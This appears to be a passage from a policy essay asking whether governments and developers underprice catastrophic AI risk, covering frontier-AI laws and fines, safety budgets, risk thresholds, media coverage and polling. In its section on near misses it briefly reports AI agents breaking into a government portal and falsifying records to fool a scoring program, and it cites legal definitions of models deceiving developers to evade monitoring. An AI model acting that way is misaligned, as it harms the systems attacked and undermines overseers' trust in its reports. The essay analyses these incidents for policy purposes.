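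A developer would appear to underprice the risk if its published estimates of the danger rose while it gave a shrinking share of its computing to safety and kept releasing models on schedule. Developers would provide evidence against underpricing if they withheld finished models for months without being legally required to, while rivals sold theirs, and embedded evaluators confirmed that safety was the reason.

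## Laws, penalties and public budgets

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The largest fine under any of the main laws is the European Union's, at 3% of a company's worldwide sales. California, New York and Illinois cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, a ten-thousandth of the $10 billion of expected yearly harm in the opening example. Public budgets for AI safety are also small. The British, American and Canadian AI safety institutes together have had roughly $105 million a year.

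### The main rules

| Rule | Main duties | Start | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
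| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Similar, with 72 hours to report | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with 72 hours to report and a yearly outside audit | January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment by independent bodies | January 2027 | None for companies that stay out | None for staying out |
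| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Signed September 2026 | None | None |

The three state laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Most duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must write and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

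The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must give expert help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition but does not count a fall in share values as property damage. The $2 trillion disaster in the opening example is 2,000 times the $1 billion threshold, so these laws cover many events that the economic models leave out.

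California added two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up independent bodies to assess AI systems, under a framework that the California State Senate calls voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press reported as an agreement to "self-police". An earlier executive order had created a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing would bring a model within the scheme, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

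### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and fined, F is the fine and G is what it gains by breaking the rule.

The developer with $200 billion of assets in the opening example saves $2.5 billion a year by refusing the safety measure, which costs $3 billion and would cut its expected liability by only $0.5 billion. Suppose a law required the measure, the developer had yearly sales of $50 billion, and a violation had a 50% chance of leading to a fine. The fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or 10% of sales, to make refusal unprofitable. The table shows what the maximum fines under existing laws would achieve, along with those in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

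| Ceiling | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Maximum fine as a share of $10 billion expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 3% of sales | $1.5 billion | $750 million | 15% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.01% |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.03% |
| Vetoed SB 1047, repeat violation, $1 billion training run | $300 million | $150 million | 3% |

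None of these penalties would change the developer's decision. Article 101 of the EU Act comes closest. The European Commission's published text caps fines at 3% of a company's sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the developer would need sales of about $167 billion before the expected fine exceeded its gain. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with sales below €500 million. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the 3% ceiling.

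State penalties have shrunk as bills moved towards law. California's vetoed bill allowed fines of 10% of the computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. Its successor initially set a maximum fine of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). New York's legislature originally passed fines of $10 million and $30 million.

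The state laws do not require the $3 billion measure, so a developer that refuses it may break no rule. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or departing from its own framework. Writing a report probably costs a large developer less than $1 million, so the fine may be enough to make it publish one. The size of the fine therefore does not establish that legislators value a catastrophe at $1 million.

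The maximum fine is much too low to deter violations when following the framework is expensive. If a developer has promised to delay any model that fails a safety test, and a delay would cost it $6 billion in profit, a $1 million fine gives it little reason to keep the promise. A developer can also avoid the conflict between promise and profit by promising less. California and Illinois both let it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Lawsuits by victims could add to the cost of a violation, but the Illinois law creates no new right for them to sue.

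### Near misses outside the law

The state laws might not have required developers to report the most informative accidents of 2026. California counts four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are deaths or injuries caused either by a loss of control or by someone gaining access to the model's parameters. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

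An OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so it would be reportable only if the deception rule applied. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Some agents falsified records, but they were trying to fool a scoring program. California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack was reportable.

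An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered more of these cases. According to the committee analysis, legislators narrowed some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. As a result, developers don't have to report many trivial failures, but officials also lose reports of the near misses they could learn most from.

Two other provisions partly fill the gap. Large developers must send California officials confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Employees who work on safety are protected from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger, even if no accident has happened.

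### Inspection and the power to stop a release

Inspections make a fine more effective by raising the chance of detecting a violation. A $1.5 billion fine with a 10% chance of detection has an expected cost of $150 million. If inspections raise that chance to 80%, the expected cost rises to $1.2 billion, though the maximum fine is the same.

Of these rules, the EU's give regulators the strongest inspection powers. The European Commission can demand documents under *Article 91*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

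Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a fifth of the developer's $50 billion in sales came from the EU and all of those sales depended on one model, withdrawing it for three months would cost $2.5 billion in sales, more than the largest possible fine. Unlike a fine, this power does not require proof that the developer was negligent. The Commission can also use it before a catastrophe happens, so it works even against a company that could never pay for the damage.

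This power applies to the European market, so it offers less protection against accidents inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, and keeping a model off the European market would not have stopped them. The Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge so far.

Illinois relies on auditors instead. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state's yearly audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and the law's other requirements, so a company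 with a weak framework could pass. None of the three states gives officials a power like the Commission's to withdraw a dangerous model.

### What governments spend

The UK has the best-funded safety institute among the countries with published figures. Its AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. In the 2026 budget, the US Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada has promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Australia announced A$29.9 million for a new institute in late 2025.

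The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also promote the use of AI and enforce rules unrelated to catastrophes. Counting only institutes also leaves out some public research, such as the work on mathematical guarantees of AI safety to which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million. Spending by intelligence agencies is mostly secret.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a full regulator that licenses plants and can shut them down. It has about 2,800 staff and a budget of nearly $1 billion a year to oversee fewer than 100 power reactors, and it recovers most of that budget in fees from the industry. The American AI centre mainly runs voluntary tests and writes guidance, so the two budgets should differ. Illinois will likewise charge large AI developers the cost of administering its law, which makes a larger budget possible without new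 taxes.

At an expected harm of $10 billion a year, the $105 million spent on the British, American and Canadian institutes pays for itself if it cuts the risk by a little over 1%, for instance from 0.5% a year to just under 0.495%. That seems achievable if their tests ever prevent a dangerous release. No one has measured how much the institutes lower the risk, or how much more a budget ten times as large would lower it, so the size of their budgets alone does not prove that governments spend too little.

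### Numerical risk limits

Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft use explicit numbers for risk. The table compares some of them with estimates of extinction risk from AI, assuming that risk is spread evenly over time.

| Danger | Harm | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site, basic safety level | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| UK nuclear site, safety objective | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10 million a year |
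| US nuclear reactor, guideline | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Large aircraft, each type of failure | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |
| AI, superforecasters in 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| AI, researchers in 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 1 in 2,000 a year |

The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is five times the UK's basic level for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people, and the researchers' estimate is 50 times that level. Extinction would also kill about 80 million times as many people, although a whole industry should perhaps have a higher limit than a single nuclear site, and AI may bring larger benefits than a power station.

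Engineers can check the nuclear and aircraft figures in a way that nobody can check the AI ones. The aircraft limit came from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Regulators attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems and assumed about 100 kinds of failure that could destroy an aircraft:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

A manufacturer can then combine the measured failure rates of individual parts to show that a design meets the limit. AI developers have no comparable list of parts and failure rates.

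Lawmakers have therefore used measurable quantities. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the state laws use 10²⁶. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Scher and colleagues argue that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction is inconsistent with how governments treat other dangers, including nuclear power.

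Limits on computing are easier to enforce than limits on risk, but they become less accurate as methods improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, and that nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. For that reason, they also want to restrict research.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers choose an acceptable level of risk and use it to decide which capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. Tests for those capabilities would guide most decisions until risk estimates became more reliable.

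No government appears to have adopted a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The California and Illinois laws require large developers to describe their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Why governments might do too little

In his Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh pointed out that each country can leave safeguards to the others. For example, a measure might cost $500 million and bring $10 billion of benefits, spread evenly over the world's population. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would receive $400 million, less than the cost, and decline. Australia, with about 0.3%, would receive $30 million. Both countries could reasonably refuse a measure worth twenty times its cost. Counting benefits to future generations would widen the gap between what the measure is worth and what today's voters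 in any one country gain.

Leigh separates two ways to reduce the danger. If δ is the chance of extinction, A is dangerous capability, D is the capacity to defend against it and M is the effort put into safety, then

dδ/dM = (∂δ/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂δ/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first term is the effect of slowing dangerous capabilities, as Scher and colleagues propose. The second is the effect of better defences, such as testing and monitoring. Leigh expects capabilities (A) to grow too quickly relative to defences (D), because companies can sell new capabilities but share the benefits of defences with rivals and the public.

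He also thinks prevention wins politicians little support, because voters notice a rescue but seldom notice a disaster that was prevented. Governments had warning of pandemics from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks, yet many rich countries lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020.

The Illinois law is a partial counterexample to Leigh's argument. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so prevention can be popular. But the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law, which makes it an easier test than a bill that would have cost them billions.

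Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to do more. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They admit that lawyers dispute the principle's exact meaning. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would have to decide how much regulation is enough, because the principle sets no budget or risk limit.

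### Why stricter rules might do harm

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis argued against banning dangerous AI. He thought a ban would be hard to enforce, let less scrupulous countries take the lead, and delay systems that could help people foresee and manage other dangers. He wanted governments to support research on safe AI instead.

If AI would add $500 billion a year to the world economy, a rule that delayed this by six months would cost about $250 billion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to lower the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by at least 12.5 percentage points. For a disaster of that size, this is a strong argument against a general slowdown but a weak one against a yearly audit.

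The same $250 billion delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.007 percentage points, counting only American deaths at $10 million each. The required reduction would be larger if the delay also held back medical advances, as in Jones's example of AI that halves the death rate.

The Trump administration's main argument against American AI rules is that they would slow American companies without making the world safer, because China would build the same systems and gain the military and economic advantage. An executive order in December 2025 described a race with adversaries and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

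Even Scher and colleagues, who are among the strongest supporters of a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They conclude that the two countries need an agreement that each can verify. The administration has a good case against a long pause by one country, but it would need different arguments against incident reports and audits, which take little time from research.

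The order also said that different state laws make compliance difficult. This argument is less persuasive for frontier AI because the three states copied so much of their laws from each other. Illinois will also let a developer comply by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, if one exists.

### Precaution without probabilities

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later oversaw federal regulation, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulation has dangers of its own. A rule that delays a risky medicine, for example, may leave patients to die without it.

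Sunstein is more favourable to precaution when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defends a limited use of the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks the rule can make sense if the worst outcome is catastrophic and people do not have to give up too much to avoid it. When people can estimate probabilities, he generally prefers to weigh expected costs and benefits.

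For AI, the answer depends on whether a rule would eliminate the worst outcome. The table shows the largest possible loss with and without a rule that costs $10 billion and is meant to prevent the $2 trillion disaster.

| | If the rule prevents the disaster | If a rival could still cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Rule | $10 billion | $2.01 trillion |

In the first case, maximin favours the rule, however unlikely the disaster is. In the second, it favours having no rule, because the worst outcome is the same with or without it and the rule adds costs. The rivalry argument is therefore as important under Sunstein's approach as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Maximin would also give no clear answer if people thought losing the race to an authoritarian state would be as bad as an AI catastrophe.

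On this reasoning, the easiest measures to defend are cheap ones that work regardless of what other countries do. For example, inspections at American companies could prevent an accident there even if China did nothing.

Governments would appear to underprice the risk if their own safety institutes found that a model could cause a disaster costing many billions of dollars, yet the developer faced only a fine of a few million for releasing it and no official could stop the release. The case for underpricing would be weaker if regulators with full access and the power to halt releases set a public limit on catastrophic risk, and independent checks showed that the leading models met it.

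## News coverage and public opinion

Most news about AI's dangers is about jobs, elections and privacy. Between 2022 and 2024, about 7% of news articles on harms from AI mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Interest jumped in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and in a poll published that month, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about human survival. But people can worry about a danger without giving up anything to reduce it, so attention is a poor measure of how much weight they give the risk.

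### Counts of news articles

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used an OpenAI model to find the 16,312 that described a harm and to sort the harms by type. An article could count under several types.

| Type of risk | Share of articles on AI harms |
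|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential group contains about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles collected. It leaves out some catastrophic risks, because the researchers classified help with building chemical or biological weapons as content safety. In a check of 1,060 harms, the model that sorted them had put about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

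Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. Both had access to the same evidence, so the difference probably reflects editors' choices and readers' tastes.

The result depends heavily on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied six countries over the same period and used a broader category for AI safety, failures and limitations, which covered 20% of American articles on AI harms. However, in this category left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control.

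News coverage also became more alarmed after ChatGPT appeared, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what the risks were. Readers of such articles learn that there is something to fear, but not how likely it is.

### Debates in parliaments

Politicians also talked about AI much more after ChatGPT's release. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. American speakers emphasised defence. Concerns about ethics and regulation can cover anything from biased hiring software to extinction, so the rise doesn't show how much politicians discussed catastrophe.

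Debate about AI can increase without producing new ideas. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the parliament's narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, even though ChatGPT was released halfway through that period and the parliament passed the AI Act.

The attention lawmakers gave to catastrophic risk varied widely between debates. Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk at one hearing and none of existential risk, though he wants politicians to discuss both. In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable that turned to existential concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), but members also discussed fake pornography and federal workers' use of chatbots.

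Campaigners can also put the subject on the agenda. In a House of Commons debate on 10 December 2025 about whether AI could kill people or escape control, one MP thanked two members of the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A count of speeches therefore partly measures how well campaigners are organised.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, though that figure can include repeat views by the same person.

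Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he thought the risk from present models was low (NDTV, *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*). Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that current models might damage infrastructure but could not cause extinction (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

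Neither man presented a new measurement of the risk, and figures similar to Hubinger's were already public. Axios notes that the Nobel prizewinning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% the year before.

A resignation is some evidence that insiders are worried, but it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger much. The open letter that AI company employees published in July had already drawn 1,324 signatures. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each signer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of resigning publicly within a year. The chance that at least one would resign is then about 73%. If the danger were much greater than people thought, and each signer were therefore twice as likely to resign, the chance would be 93%. Someone who had given this more dangerous case a 10% probability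 should raise it only to about 12% after seeing one resignation.

The alarm had some basis, however. Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack, which was new evidence about what AI agents would do, and some of September's attention was probably a late reaction to the attack. Amodei's call for slower progress four days after the resignation kept the subject in the news.

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Donald Trump, also wanted federal action. Trump rejected a ban because he wanted the United States to lead the AI race. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties floating proposals after the summer's cyber incidents. But the House was in recess until November, and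 the White House accord that companies signed on 29 September was voluntary.

### What the polls asked

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Coxon's post. The figures below come from a Politico and Public First survey, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026); a Reuters and Ipsos survey, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questions are paraphrased.

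| Poll, September 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Politico/Public First | Should AI development pause to reduce the risks? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
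| Reuters/Ipsos | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of other countries? | Safety 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Concerned 73% |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards? | Support 86% |

People may not mean these answers literally. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. The 17% who thought destruction almost certain were also far more pessimistic than most AI researchers, whose median estimate is 5% or 10%.

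Question wording affects the trade-offs people seem willing to make. When Reuters and Ipsos made respondents choose between safety and staying ahead, most chose safety. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults, and most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they also wanted development to slow down. A government could not easily do both without an agreement with China. CBS respondents were also more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own.

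Concern has also become more partisan. The share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups saw the same advances and accidents, so evidence alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

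The September publicity may have changed opinion less than the number of views suggests. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but with about 1,300 people in each poll, a change that small could easily be due to chance.

Pollsters raised the subject in all of these polls, so the results measure concern when prompted. A pollster could find out whether AI is a priority by asking people to name the country's most important problem, or to rank AI against prices, health care and crime. Someone who is very concerned about AI may still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Axios reports that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream subject.

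Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They believe people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect such a large danger with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for organisations that try to influence the public or policy, so they have a practical interest in which messages work.

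### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think discussion of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee took a similar view of apocalyptic fears, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out (*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*).

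Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

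Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
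| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels are corrected for multiple testing, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and could otherwise expect three or four false positives by chance.

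Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. The only sign that it distracted them from present harms was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which did not recur in the third. The third experiment's result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

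The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of heavy coverage. Participants could also rate every harm as serious, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. A better way to test for crowding out would be to ask officials or voters to divide a fixed budget, or to count hearings on present harms before and after a wave of news about extinction risk.

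In the news counts for the period before 2025, articles on societal harms outnumbered those on existential risk by seven to one. This gives little support to critics who say that coverage of existential risk crowds out coverage of societal harms.

### Warnings as marketing

Hubinger's reply came weeks before Anthropic's share sale, and many people saw it as what Axios calls "fear marketing". A company that describes its product as dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and strict rules could keep out smaller rivals. Critics add that talk of extinction attracts investment. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the fear.

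Coxon is hard to fit into this account. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. By leaving, he gave up shares in a company about to sell stock at a very high valuation. He may have gained fame, but he didn't stand to profit from raising that valuation. This is evidence of his sincerity but doesn't show whether his former employers were sincere.

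Private records would be more useful for judging the companies. If executives were exaggerating for commercial reasons, their internal messages should sound calmer than their public statements. Coxon claims that senior people express more fear in private than to the press. Emails released in a lawsuit or an official investigation could show whether he is right.

The rules a company supports are another clue to its motives. A company that wants protection from competitors should favour paperwork that large firms can easily afford, while one that fears a disaster should also accept limits that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and keep supporting them after its shares are sold.

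Whether the people warning about the danger are sincere or have something to sell doesn't show how large it is. People who dismiss the risk may have interests too, since a slowdown would cost chipmakers and data-centre builders a great deal of money.

### Attention without money

Public attention to AI risk sometimes leads governments to act. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI after alarm about existential threats spread in late 2022 and early 2023. Britain's AI safety institute is now comparatively well funded.

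The amount of public discussion about a danger is only loosely connected to how well it is managed. Many rich countries were unprepared for Covid despite years of warnings about pandemics. Aircraft must meet a strict failure limit, though few passengers have heard of it.

There is also no benchmark for what share of news articles a 5% chance of extinction deserves, so a figure of 7% can't be called too high or too low. Budgets and penalties are easier to judge because people can compare them with expected losses in dollars.

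Public opinion would be evidence of underpricing if voters who had seen the range of forecasts and the likely costs consistently chose to spend much more than their governments do on preventing an AI disaster, even at the expense of other programmes they valued. If they chose to spend no more than governments already do, that would be evidence against underpricing.
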